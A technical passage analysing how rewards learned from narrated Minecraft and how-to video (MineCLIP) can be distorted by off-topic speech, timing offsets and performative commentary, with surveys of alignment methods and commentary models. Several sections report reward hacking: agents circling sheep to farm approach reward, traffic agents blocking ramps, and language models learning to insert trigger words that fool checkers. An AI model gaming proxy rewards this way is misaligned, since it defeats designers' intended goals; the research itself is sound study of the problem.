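A perfectly trained model, as noted earlier, learns how much more probable the words become once one knows the picture. To see why, take a clip $v$ and $N$ texts, of which one comes from the same moment of video and the others come from elsewhere. If text $t_i$ is the clip's partner, the probability of drawing this particular set is $p(t_i \mid v)$ multiplied by the plain probabilities $p(t_l)$ of all the other texts. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that $t_i$ is the partner:

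$$P(i \mid v, t_1, \dots, t_N) = \frac{p(t_i \mid v)/p(t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(t_j \mid v)/p(t_j)}$$

The InfoNCE loss is lowest when the share the model assigns to each text equals this probability. The model's share has the same form, with $\exp(s(v,t))$ in place of each ratio, where $s$ is the similarity score divided by the temperature. The two are equal when $\exp(s)$ is proportional to the ratio. This optimum does not depend on the number of texts in the batch, as *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* points out.

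"Proportional" leaves some slack. If training only compared texts for a given clip, each clip could add its own constant to all its scores without changing the loss, as a derivation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows. MineCLIP's second loss, which compares clips for a given text, removes this freedom. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, give the optimum for the two losses together:

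$$s^*(v,t) = \log \frac{p(v,t)}{p(v)\,p(t)} + C$$

Here $C$ is the same constant for all clips and texts, and the logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a limitation of this result: training does not determine $C$, so the ratio itself cannot be computed from a trained model. This does not affect MineCLIP's reward, because $C$ cancels in the softmax.

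The fraction inside the logarithm, $R$, is 1 if people say the phrase over such a clip as often as they say it in general, 20 if they say it twenty times as often, and 0.1 if a tenth as often. The formula has no term for whether anyone is doing the task.

At the optimum, the probability $P$ in MineCLIP's reward becomes

$$P = \frac{R(v,g)}{\sum_k R(v,g_k)} = \frac{p(v \mid g)}{\sum_k p(v \mid g_k)}$$

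where $g$ is the task phrase, the $g_k$ are all the phrases in the comparison, and the softmax uses the same temperature as in training. The term $p(v \mid g)$ is how common the footage is among moments when people say $g$. The agent therefore learns to produce footage that is typical of moments when people talk about shearing and less typical of moments when they talk about milking or hunting.

Real models only approach this optimum. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may get stuck at a worse solution, and that the similarity of two lists of numbers cannot reproduce every pattern of ratios. MineCLIP also started from a model trained on captioned pictures, and Fan and colleagues made only two passes through the 640,000 pairs. The formula shows the direction in which narration shifts the score, but the trained model may end up well short of the optimum.

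### Off-topic speech shrinks the contrast

Suppose that a share $e$ of the texts has nothing to do with the clips beside them. Pairs in the training data then occur with probability $(1-e)\,p(v,t) + e\,p(v)\,p(t)$. Dividing by $p(v)\,p(t)$ gives the new ratio:

$$R' = (1-e)R + e$$

Let $e$ be 0.7, roughly the share of sentences in HTM-Align that describe nothing visible. If a clip of shearing has a ratio of 20 for "shear a sheep", the ratio drops to 6.7. If an empty field has a ratio of 0.1, it rises to 0.73. Shearing still scores higher, because $R'$ goes up whenever $R$ does, but its score is now about 9 times the field's instead of 200 times.

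The formula assumes that off-topic speech contains the phrase as often as other speech does. Most greetings and advertisements never mention shearing, so they don't affect its ratio. The ratio depends on the share of the phrase's mentions that are unrelated to the picture, which could be well below 0.7 and differs from phrase to phrase.

MineCLIP's reward is less predictable than the ratio because it also depends on the competing phrases. Suppose there are three, each with a ratio of 0.1 for the clip of shearing. Off-topic speech then lowers the reward for shearing, the right behaviour, by a third, from 0.74 to 0.50. The wrong behaviour loses almost all of its reward. If a view of grass and sky has a ratio of 0.1 for "shear a sheep" and 0.02 for each competing phrase, its reward falls from 0.38 to 0.01. This happens because off-topic speech gives every phrase the same minimum, which makes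 the small differences between phrases that all fit badly matter much less.

### Timing offsets reward the wrong phase

Shearing a sheep has three phases: the player approaches, shears, and walks away. Suppose the phases are equally common in the footage and players mostly say the phrase before or after shearing.

| Phase | Share of footage | Share of mentions | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 33% | 50% | 1.5 |
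| Shear | 33% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Walk away | 33% | 30% | 0.9 |

Approaching has the highest reward, and even walking away has a higher reward than shearing. If the reward at each step is $R$, an agent that spends equal time on all three phases averages 1.0 per step. An agent that never shears, but circles the sheep so that it always seems to be approaching, averages 1.5. More footage of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in this ranking.

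A bonus for the wool can help if it is large enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, approaching forever earns a discounted return of $1.5/(1-0.99) = 150$. If shearing ends the episode, the bonus has to exceed roughly 150 for the agent to prefer shearing.

Another remedy is to reward the agent only when the MineCLIP score reaches a new maximum for the episode, as *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) does with its Minecraft agent, DECKARD. The agent then soon stops getting reward for circling a sheep. But in this example it gets none from the score for shearing either, because the score already peaked during the approach. It has to learn to shear from DECKARD's separate reward of 1 for obtaining the item. Fan and colleagues' formula for stationary things, which rewards changes in probability, has a similar limit. Without discounting, the changes add up to the last value minus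 the first, so the agent gets the most reward if the episode ends while it is still approaching.

### Performance can reverse the order

Suppose the narration is accurate and perfectly timed. Players succeed at a task 8 times in 10. They mention the task in 10 percent of successes, which are routine, and in 60 percent of failures, which make better entertainment. Overall they mention it in $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.2$ of attempts. The ratio of each outcome's mention rate to the overall rate is $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ for success and $0.6/0.2 = 3.0$ for failure, so the learned reward is six times as high for failure as for success.

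The factor of six comes from the rates of mention alone, so using skilled players does not fix the problem. If players succeeded only 2 times in 10, the ratios would be 0.2 and 1.2, still six to one.

People also leave out the ordinary when they are not performing. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines this in the captions used to train vision-language models. People who caption a picture tend to omit how many objects it shows and how those objects are arranged in space and time. The paper explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, which include giving enough information while being brief. Players who perform for an audience have an additional reason to pass over routine success.

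The example depends on three assumptions that may not hold. First, success and failure must look different within 16 frames, or the model will give both the same score. Second, players must use words close to the task phrase when they fail. If they shout "not the lava!", the footage may become associated with lava, and the score for "shear a sheep" may stay mostly unchanged. Third, the successes nobody mentions must be in the training data, paired with other words. MineCLIP's keyword filter will have dropped some of them, which leaves the model with too little data on ordinary success but does not train it to score that success low.

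### Random and systematic mismatch

Off-topic speech spread evenly over the footage weakens the reward, whereas timing offsets and performance can shift it toward different behaviour. Adding evenly spread off-topic speech does not correct these other two flaws. The table is based on the assumption that 70 percent of mentions are unrelated to the picture.

| On screen | $R$ from offset or performance alone | $R$ with off-topic speech added |
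|---|---|---|
| Approach | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Shear | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Walk away | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Success | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Failure | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The differences shrink, but every wrong order stays wrong.

Researchers have tested a similar distinction by training language models with a reward of 1 if an automatic checker accepts an answer and 0 if it does not. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls the checker's errors random if their rate depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. It calls them systematic if they also depend on the question or on what the model wrote, for example if the checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

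For random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share $p$ of wrong answers changes during training:

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

Here $\delta_{FN}$ is the chance that a right answer gets no reward, $\delta_{FP}$ the chance that a wrong answer gets one, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the reward. $J$ is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. Wrong answers eventually disappear if $J$ is positive, and its size affects only how long this takes. If $J$ is negative, they replace the right answers. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a model that writes Python code, learning reversed where $J$ changes sign, as predicted.

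The factor $1-e$ in the off-topic case resembles $J$. It shrinks the difference in reward between good and bad behaviour but never makes it negative. In the performance case, the difference in reward between success and failure is $0.5 - 3.0 = -2.5$, so training pushes towards failure.

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. They then made the checker accept every answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off lower than normal. When it was "python", they wrote code-like text followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

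Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the models already produced the rewarded pattern before training and whether answers with that pattern tended to be right. By this reasoning, rewarding an agent for approaching sheep is like rewarding "Certainly". Agents often approach sheep and have to do so before they can shear them, so learning would probably stall at the approach. Rewarding an agent for driving sheep into lava is more like rewarding "python" because it conflicts with the task, but an untrained agent may rarely do this by chance.

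The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted answers close to the right one. When the team halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse. Likewise, knowing that 15 percent of sentences in HTM-Align are well aligned is not enough to predict what a reward model will score highly. That also depends on how the other 85 percent go wrong.

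Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors and reach the same general conclusion, with exceptions. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards for 40 percent of the questions scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, against 76 percent with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of the questions were reversed. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. All this evidence comes from language models with automatic checkers, so it supports the distinction for game agents only by analogy.

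### Where the distinction becomes less clear

In the experiments with random errors, a wrong answer that is rewarded once usually isn't rewarded the next time. MineCLIP's weights, however, stay fixed while the agent learns. If a chance mismatch in the training footage raised the score of a certain cliff, the agent gets the same undeserved reward every time it visits that cliff. This is a systematic error by Egashira and colleagues' definition. Random mismatch in the footage can therefore cause systematic errors in the reward, unless there is enough footage for the mismatch to average out.

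**Limited footage** makes this more likely. Off-topic speech multiplies the differences the model has to detect by $1-e$, and the data needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. At $e = 0.7$, the model needs about 11 times as many mentions. By this rough measure, 640,000 noisy pairs are equivalent to about 58,000 clean ones. Common phrases still have enough examples, but a task that players mention 50 times in the whole collection has the equivalent of only four or five clean ones.

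**Off-topic speech tied to certain scenes**, like the greetings over opening screens, does not average out. Players may chat about their sheep farm mainly while digging, when little else is going on. Let $u$ be how many times as common this chat is over a given clip as it is overall. The ratio becomes $(1-e)R + e\,u$, and the earlier formula is the special case $u = 1$. The ratio is 2.1 for a tunnel with $R = 0.1$ and $u = 3$, and 1.6 for a meadow with a distant sheep, with $R = 4$ and $u = 0.5$. The tunnel therefore scores higher than the meadow for "shear a sheep".

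Jiang and colleagues use this effect on purpose. When training their own reward model, they replace some matched clips with random ones. The smaller the target looks on screen, the more often they do this, up to half the time. By the formula, a ratio of 20 drops to roughly 10 if the sheep is tiny and stays at 20 if it is close, so the score rises as the agent approaches. They first tried giving pairs with small targets less weight in training, but this failed because the model still learned to separate matched from unmatched pairs.

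Long clips tolerate small offsets and can even restore the right order. Suppose that approaching, shearing and walking away each last five seconds, and that a 15-second clip is centred on the phase in which the player speaks. The clip then also shows the phase before and the phase after. Shearing appears in every clip, approaching in 70 percent of them and walking away in 50 percent. If the model credits everything in a clip equally, shearing scores highest. This works because some remarks come before shearing and others after it. If players always spoke while approaching, approaching and shearing would tie.

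**The agent's search** has the opposite effect, because it finds errors that would be harmless on average. Suppose the model's errors, measured on the logarithm of the ratio, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7, and an agent tries 1,000 useless behaviours. The most overrated one will score about 2.3 too high. In the off-topic example, the gap between shearing and the empty field on this scale was 5.3 without off-topic speech and 2.2 with it. The most overrated behaviour would score far below shearing without off-topic speech, but about the same as shearing with it. Random mismatch can therefore redirect a reward indirectly, by making the gap small enough for the model's errors to close.

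### Kinds of misspecification and stronger agents

Reward designers can make comparable errors without any narration. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of error in a proxy reward, the reward an agent trains on in place of the one its designers intend. The paper's example is a traffic system that should keep commutes short and acceleration low.

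- **Misweighting:** the proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance, for instance by penalizing acceleration too little.
- **Ontological error:** the proxy captures the same concept with a different quantity, such as the average speed of cars in place of the average commute.
- **Scope error:** the proxy measures the right thing in only part of the domain, such as on highways but not on local streets.

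Evenly spread off-topic speech is closest to misweighting. On its own it mostly weakens the reward, but MineCLIP's reward is only one part of what the agent trains on. If that reward shrinks while the penalty for abrupt actions stays the same, the agent has relatively more reason to move smoothly and less to find a sheep. A timing offset causes an ontological error because it substitutes the moment of talking for the moment of acting. Performance best fits the scope category, because speech covers only the moments worth mentioning. The fit is imperfect because the worked example also reversed the order of success and failure, which is more than an omission.

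Pan and colleagues built nine proxies for four simulated settings (traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and the video game Riverraid) and trained agents of different sizes on them. For five of the proxies, agents that optimized the proxy better did worse on the true reward. These were one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with a scope error. This pattern is consistent with the idea that a faint reward does less harm than a redirected one, but nine hand-picked examples are too few to establish it. Even a misweighted Riverraid proxy that Pan and colleagues count as harmless began to lower the true reward when agents trained on it for long enough.

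In four of the five harmful cases, the change was sudden. When the proxy was average speed, small agents controlling cars on a ramp let them merge onto the highway, which slowed traffic a little. Larger agents stopped the cars on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed while those on the ramp never got anywhere. Yet the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most settings, including some in which agents exploited the difference.

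For the offset example, this suggests that a clumsy agent might shear the sheep more often than a skilled one. The clumsy agent would bump into the sheep while approaching and sometimes shear it by accident, whereas a skilled agent could stay at the distance where the learned reward is highest. Success with a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a reward learned from narration is sound.

### Why low error on the training footage is not enough

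A low training loss means that a model predicts well which words accompany which footage. In the offset and performance examples, even a model with the lowest possible loss orders the rewards incorrectly. Detecting this error requires comparing the model's scores with what happens in the clips.

Suppose someone did so and found the reward almost always right. The result would still be an average over footage of people playing, and the agent chooses its own footage. Let $\hat{r}$ be the learned reward, $r$ the right one, $p(v)$ how common a clip is in the training footage and $\pi(v)$ how common it is in the agent's play. Then

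$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat{r} - r| \;\le\; \max_v \frac{\pi(v)}{p(v)} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{p}|\hat{r} - r|$$

If the reward is off by 1 in one clip out of a thousand and correct in the rest, its average error on the footage is 0.001. But for an agent that spends all its time in the situation shown in that clip, the average error is 1. Uesaka and colleagues prove a guarantee for classifiers built on the optimal score, which is also an average over the training distribution.

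*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one in the situations that some base policy visits. Optimizing the proxy takes the agent to other situations, where the correlation can break down and the agent can end up doing worse than the base policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that if the agent may adopt any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant or when both rank all policies identically. Nearly every imperfect proxy therefore allows some policy change that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, though the theorem does not show that training will find such a change.

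As a remedy, *Correlated Proxies* penalizes the agent for visiting situations much more or less often than the base policy does. For a reward learned from narrated footage, human play would be the obvious base. MineCLIP's penalty for abrupt actions makes the agent's movements more human but does not control where it spends its time, so an agent can still circle a sheep smoothly for a whole episode. Penalizing departures from how human players spend their time would limit the circling, since people rarely circle a sheep for long, but the reward would still favour approaching the sheep over shearing it.

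## Training experiments on how-to videos that allow for mismatched speech

Between 2019 and 2024, several teams changed contrastive training for how-to videos so that the words recorded with a clip no longer had to be its only correct match, and measured whether this improved the video models. Their experiments involved no agents or rewards, but they are relevant to both because a model trained on how-to videos was later used as a reward for robots.

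The teams mainly used two kinds of test. In retrieval, the model receives a description and ranks a large set of short clips by their similarity to it. The result is the percentage of descriptions whose correct clip ranks in the top one, five or ten. In localization, the model receives a sentence and one long video, and scores how well each moment matches the sentence. The result is the percentage of sentences for which the highest-scoring moment falls inside the span annotators marked.

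### A choice of sentences for each clip

After building HowTo100M, Miech and colleagues developed a training loss called MIL-NCE. MIL stands for multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of examples without identifying which ones it fits. In their example, the sentence spoken while a person sands wood doesn't describe the sanding, but sentences shortly before or after contain the words "sander" and "sanding down". MIL-NCE therefore counts several neighbouring sentences as possible matches.

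Let $s(v,t)$ be the similarity of clip $v$ and sentence $t$, and let $\mathcal{N}$ be the mismatched pairs in the batch that involve either of them. The ordinary contrastive loss, here with both kinds of mismatch in one sum, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(v,t)}}{e^{s(v,t)} + \sum_{(v',t') \in \mathcal{N}} e^{s(v',t')}}$$

MIL-NCE replaces the single term for the clip's own sentence with a sum over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidates, namely that sentence and its nearest neighbours in time:

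$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIL-NCE}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{P}} e^{s(v,t)}}{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{P}} e^{s(v,t)} + \sum_{(v',t') \in \mathcal{N}} e^{s(v',t')}}$$

Suppose three candidate sentences have exponential terms of 1, 1 and 8, and the terms for the mismatched pairs add up to 10. The clip's own sentence is one of the two with a 1. The ordinary loss is $-\log(1/11)$, or 2.4, and training pulls the clip towards a sentence that doesn't describe it. The MIL-NCE loss is $-\log(10/20)$, or 0.69. It divides the pull according to each candidate's share of the candidates' total, so the third sentence gets 80 percent and the other two get 10 percent each.

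The model's current scores determine which sentence counts most. This works if the scores start out roughly right, but it can reinforce a mistake.

Miech and colleagues trained on 120 million pairs, each consisting of 3.2 seconds of video and up to 16 words. They varied the number of candidates and got these percentages:

| Test | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking clips retrieved in the top 10 (YouCook2) | 29.1 | 33.6 | 35.0 | 33.1 | 32.4 | 28.3 |
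| General web clips retrieved in the top 10 (MSR-VTT) | 27.0 | 30.2 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 29.2 | 30.4 |
| Actions recognized (UCF-101) | 77.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Actions recognized (HMDB-51) | 55.4 | 57.8 | 56.7 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 51.4 |

Three to five candidate captions work best. At about four seconds per caption, five captions span about 20 seconds and 33 span more than two minutes, by which time the cook has usually moved on. We would expect this pattern if many useful sentences were several seconds out of sync with the video.

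Localization did not improve. On CrossTask, a set of how-to videos in which annotators marked when each step happens, the score was 35.6 with one candidate and 34.2 with five. The drop is small and may be noise. But it is plausible that a loss which lets a clip claim sentences from ten seconds away teaches the model more about what happens in a video than about when. (A much larger training run later reached 40.5, well above the previous best of 33.6.)

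Two other comparisons by Miech and colleagues are relevant to MineCLIP. When they joined the five candidate sentences into one long text, which resembles MineCLIP's stretches of up to 77 tokens, the YouCook2 score was 31.9, better than with a single sentence but worse than with MIL-NCE. They also found that elaborate text encoders did worse on retrieval than a simple one that largely ignores word order, and concluded that matching the main keywords is usually enough. Relying on keywords is a drawback for a reward, because "shear a sheep" and "hunt a sheep" share "sheep", the keyword that is easiest to see.

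MIL-NCE can handle small timing offsets, but it can't reject all the speech near a clip. If all five candidate sentences are about the cook's sister, training still pushes the model to match the clip to at least one of them.

### Leaving sentences unmatched

Ko and colleagues changed the training so that it can skip sentences. They started from dynamic time warping, a standard method for aligning two sequences. It puts the clips along one side of a grid and the sentences along the other, fills each cell with the distance between that clip and that sentence, and finds the path from one corner to the opposite one with the smallest total distance. The path has to include every clip and every sentence, so the method matches even a greeting to some clip. Because the path can only move forward, the method also fails on the out-of-order steps described earlier.

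VT-TWINS adds dummy entries with a fixed penalty, so the alignment path can skip any clip-sentence pair with a higher one. It also shuffles nearby clips and sentences during training, favouring swaps between similar ones, and blends each cell of the alignment matrix with its neighbours so that a clip can match several sentences.

Ko and colleagues added these changes one at a time and tested each version on CrossTask. Shuffling raised the score from 22.9 to 23.5. Skipping, which handles off-topic speech, gave the largest gain, raising the score to 26.9, and blending raised it to 28.2. Shuffling without the preference for similar items lowered the score to 17.4, so allowing any order is worse than not allowing shuffling.

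The full model scored 40.7 on CrossTask, while MIL-NCE scored 35.5 in the same comparison. This was probably not the strongest MIL-NCE model, since Miech and colleagues had already reported 40.5.

### Two networks that have to agree

Han and colleagues changed the labels themselves. Their Temporal Alignment Network takes 64 seconds of video and the sentences spoken during that time, and scores each sentence's similarity to the video at each second. Because it processes video and text jointly, it can use context. The sentence before "now add them to the pan", for example, may make clear what "them" refers to. A separate network, the dual encoder, processes video and text independently, as MineCLIP does, and compares them only at the end. It cannot use the surrounding sentences, but it is better at detecting a sentence that matches nothing in the video.

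Both networks first train on the original caption times. Then they begin to relabel the data:

1. For each sentence, each network finds the stretch of video with the highest average similarity. The stretch is as long as the original caption.
2. If the two stretches overlap, the sentence gets a new time that covers both. If they don't, it keeps its old time.
3. The system ranks the sentences by the two networks' combined similarity scores. It trains on the top half as matches and treats the bottom half as unalignable.

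The procedure gives new times to about 30 percent of the sentences. Slowly updated copies of the two networks assign these times, because otherwise the networks can converge on matching but useless outputs, such as placing every sentence at the same moment.

On HTM-Align, the team's hand-annotated cooking videos, MIL-NCE located 31.3 percent of the alignable sentences. The Temporal Alignment Network located 45.8 percent before relabelling and 49.4 percent after it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the network processing a longer stretch of video. Relabelling helped more with distinguishing alignable sentences from unalignable ones, raising that score from 73.0 to 82.4 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

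When the team filtered more strictly, keeping only the top quarter of sentences, the network located 42.5 percent, fewer than with no relabelling. This happened even though a quarter is close to the true share of alignable sentences, about 30 percent. Han and colleagues suspect that the stricter filter left too little variety to learn from.

The benefits carried over to other tasks, though some were small. In YouCook2 retrieval, relabelling raised the share of descriptions whose clip ranked first from 16.8 to 20.1 percent. On Breakfast, a set of videos of people preparing breakfast, the network assigned 65.1 percent of frames to the right action, compared with 59.3 percent for MIL-NCE. Retraining the MIL-NCE video encoder with the new sentence times raised its accuracy at recognizing actions from 82.1 to 83.2 percent on UCF-101 and from 55.7 to 56.2 percent on the larger Kinetics-400. These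 gains were the smallest, although this experiment is the most relevant to a reward model, which would use such an encoder.

The method can repair longer offsets and reject off-topic speech. But agreement between the two networks is weaker evidence of correct alignment than it seems, because both learned from the same captions and MIL-NCE features. If speakers tend to announce a step while fetching its tools, both networks may match the sentence to the fetching instead of the step.

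### Rewriting speech as steps

The methods so far choose among the narrators' original sentences. Li and colleagues instead rewrote the sentences from 370,000 cooking and entertaining videos in HowTo100M to create a dataset called HowToStep.

They first replaced YouTube's captions with transcripts from WhisperX, a newer speech recognizer with more accurate timing. Then they gave the language model Llama 2 about ten sentences at a time and asked it to summarize them as short steps with one action each, leaving out colloquial remarks. To time each step, they used the times of the most similar sentences in the transcript. They trained an alignment network on these rough times, then moved each step to the moment the network scored highest and discarded steps that scored low everywhere, which left about four million steps.

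The new transcripts raised the score on HTM-Align from 61.3 to 70.0 but slightly lowered it on HT-Step, which tests whether the model can locate steps from a written how-to article. The gain on HTM-Align supports the earlier suspicion that some of the measured offset comes from YouTube's caption times and not from the speakers. Adding the rewritten steps to the training data raised the HTM-Align score by only 1.6 points but raised the HT-Step score from 34.7 to 46.4. So rewriting helps most when the test sentences are also written instructions, since a rewritten step like "shear a sheep" reads more like an instruction than like speech.

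Re-timing also raised the HT-Step score, from 36.0 to 43.7, when Li and colleagues trained only on the steps. It hardly helped when the rough times came from comparing the steps directly with the video, because the network then learned to reproduce its own labels. Training on steps with times that the language model supplied gave a score of only 19.6, although the prompt also differed.

The team checked 853 sentences from 10 videos by hand to see how clean the result was. The share that described something visible rose from 30.1 to 60.6 percent, and the share that was well aligned rose from 21.9 to 52.5 percent, but nearly half of the steps were still not well aligned. Some errors involve similar actions. In one video, the network misplaced both "Remove toast from the oven" and "Toast bread on the other side", which look alike, especially when something blocks the view.

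The paper's only complete example, a recipe for lemonade with wine, shows that rewriting can scramble steps and lose details. The speaker adds lemon juice, then the wine ("the whole darn bottle"), then syrup, and finally whisks everything together. In the rewritten list, the whisking comes first, then the syrup, then the lemon juice and wine. The list leaves out the greeting and the request to follow on Instagram, but it also omits the amount of wine and the lemon slices in the pitcher.

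Rewriting could remove some performative narration in the same way. A player's shouting might become a calmer but still accurate sentence, such as "The sheep walks into lava". But Llama 2 received only the transcript, so it couldn't add routine successes the player never mentioned.

None of these methods checks whether the act succeeded. If a cook says "flip the pancake" and the pancake lands on the floor, an alignment network may well place the sentence at the flip, and the rewritten step would be the same as if the flip had worked. This rarely matters in how-to videos, which tend to show successful attempts. It would matter much more in Minecraft commentary, where failures get much of the attention.

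### Models that produce commentary

Since then, much of the work on timed speech has moved from scoring a clip against a sentence to generating the sentence. In *LiveCC*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sequences that alternate between two frames from each second of video and the words spoken during that second. The model learns to predict the words from everything that came before. It can learn from a remark made after an event, because the earlier frames show the event, but a remark made beforehand refers to something the model has not yet received.

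Chen and colleagues filtered the speech more carefully than Fan and colleagues did for MineCLIP. They used a text-only language model to measure how predictable each transcript was and kept the middle range, because very predictable speech probably doesn't depend on the picture and very unpredictable speech is often badly transcribed. They also removed videos that mostly show someone talking to the camera.

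For comparison, a second model was trained in the ordinary way, with the whole transcript placed after the video. The language model GPT-4o then compared each model's sports commentary with its own and chose the one closer to what the human commentator had said. The model trained on timed words won 32.9 percent of its comparisons, and the model trained the ordinary way won 14.0 percent. The two models did about equally well at answering questions about videos (61.0 and 61.1 percent correct).

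Doubling the training data from 5 to 10 million clips raised the commentary's win rate to 36.0 percent but lowered the question-answering score to 58.0 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to training on a single kind of data. The judge also compared the texts for style, so a model can win by sounding like a commentator, and it gets credit for reproducing any bias in what commentators choose to mention.

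In *SoccerNarrate*, Jia, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 45 football matches with known events. They scored the commentary by F1, which combines the share of events it mentions with the share of its mentions that are correct. LiveCC scored 2.7 out of 100, and 9.7 after further training on football commentary. StreamingVLM, a similar model built for sports, went from 28.5 to 30.0. Jia and colleagues explain that a single second of speech rarely names an event, so a model can learn to predict each second well without learning to say "goal".

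The remedy is preference training, which raises the probability of one text and lowers that of another. The preferred text is the human commentary around an event, and the rejected text is commentary on a different kind of event in the same match. Both sound equally professional, so they differ only in the event they describe. This training raised StreamingVLM's score from 30.0 to 46.9, whereas training on the preferred texts alone gave 31.8. Windows of 15 seconds worked best, while 40-second windows did worse and one-second windows hardly helped. The best length is again close to the roughly 20 seconds covered by MIL-NCE's five captions.

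Annotators label the event types, so the method depends on information from outside the speech. Even with these labels, telling success from failure remains hard. The model mentioned 96.8 percent of goals, but only 31.4 percent of its goal mentions were correct, with repeated and badly timed mentions also counted as errors. Across all event types, 78 percent of false mentions came within 30 seconds of a real event of another type, and Jia and colleagues point out that a shot can quickly become a goal.

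The test also leaves out kick-offs, throw-ins and clearances because commentators rarely mention such routine actions. A model that ignores these actions, as commentators usually do, can therefore still get a perfect score.

Games can supply event labels without annotators. *DirCast* (Gao, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to choose the camera and commentate for Dota 2, a team battle game. The training data included the casters' speech, timed word by word, and the game's record of kills and destroyed buildings. The model's commentary won 29.2 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o, while the best of eleven earlier models won 19.4 percent. These win rates are weak evidence of whether the words match the play, but the data from 27 professional matches would allow the comparison of game log and transcript suggested earlier.

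### Captions without a speaker

Other researchers have stopped relying on what people said. HowToCaption is an intermediate step. The review *Leveraging Auxiliary Information in Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025) describes it as 1.2 million how-to videos whose speech a language model turned into proper captions. The text still comes from the speaker, as in HowToStep.

More recent datasets use captions that models generate from the video itself. *Action100M* (2026) criticizes captions taken from speech recognition and video metadata as short, generic and only weakly connected to the physical actions. It instead divides each video into nested segments and captions them at several levels of detail. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) also uses generated, time-stamped captions for the whole video, events and single actions.

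Captions of this kind, like narration made for the purpose, can largely avoid all three flaws of YouTube speech, but they have errors of their own. If a captioning model cannot tell a sheared sheep from a woolly one, any reward model trained on its captions will have the same weakness.

A direct test would change the text but keep the videos the same. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) does this for a model trained on what young children see and hear. It replaces the recorded speech to the children with captions written by GPT-4o, and includes samples of real speech in each prompt to keep the style similar. The same swap on MineCLIP's footage would help separate the effect of the narration from the effects of the short window and the domain gap.

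### What better scores say about a reward

A model with a higher retrieval score matches more descriptions to the right clips. A reward model needs this ability, for example to tell sheep from cows. But in YouCook2 the model picks one clip out of about 3,500, and most of the wrong ones show other food or tools, so recognizing the ingredients helps a lot. An agent learning to shear has a sheep in view much of the time, so its reward has to distinguish using the shears from standing next to the sheep. Retrieval scores and reward quality can therefore diverge, as they did when researchers retrained the Minecraft reward model on cleaned footage.

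Localization is closer to what a reward has to do, because the wrong moments come from the same video as the right one. But the usual measure depends only on the highest-scoring moment. Suppose a model gives one second of shearing a score of 0.31 and the 40 seconds of standing around before it a score of 0.30. The model passes, but an agent rewarded with that score gets almost as much per second for standing next to the sheep, and it can stand there indefinitely. The measure can also be too strict. A model whose score peaks a second late, when the bare sheep is in view, fails but might make a good reward, since the agent has to shear the sheep to reach that point.

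In these localization tests, a person always performs the described action somewhere in the video. An agent in training mostly fails, and often moves the camera in ways no person would. A more informative test would give the model successful and failed attempts at the same task, including some by half-trained agents, and measure how often the successes score higher. Minecraft would suit this test because the game records whether the player succeeded at a task such as collecting wool.

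## What Minecraft agents did under a reward learned from YouTube commentary

Fan and colleagues trained agents on MineCLIP's reward for 12 tasks and counted how often they succeeded. Four tasks involved farm animals, four involved fighting monsters, and four were creative tasks whose success the game cannot check. They trained one agent for each group of four tasks, repeated the training with three random seeds, and tested every agent for 200 episodes per task.

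### Eight tasks that the game can check

The table shows average success rates in percent. Agents in the last column received a reward only when they succeeded.

| Task | MineCLIP reward | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
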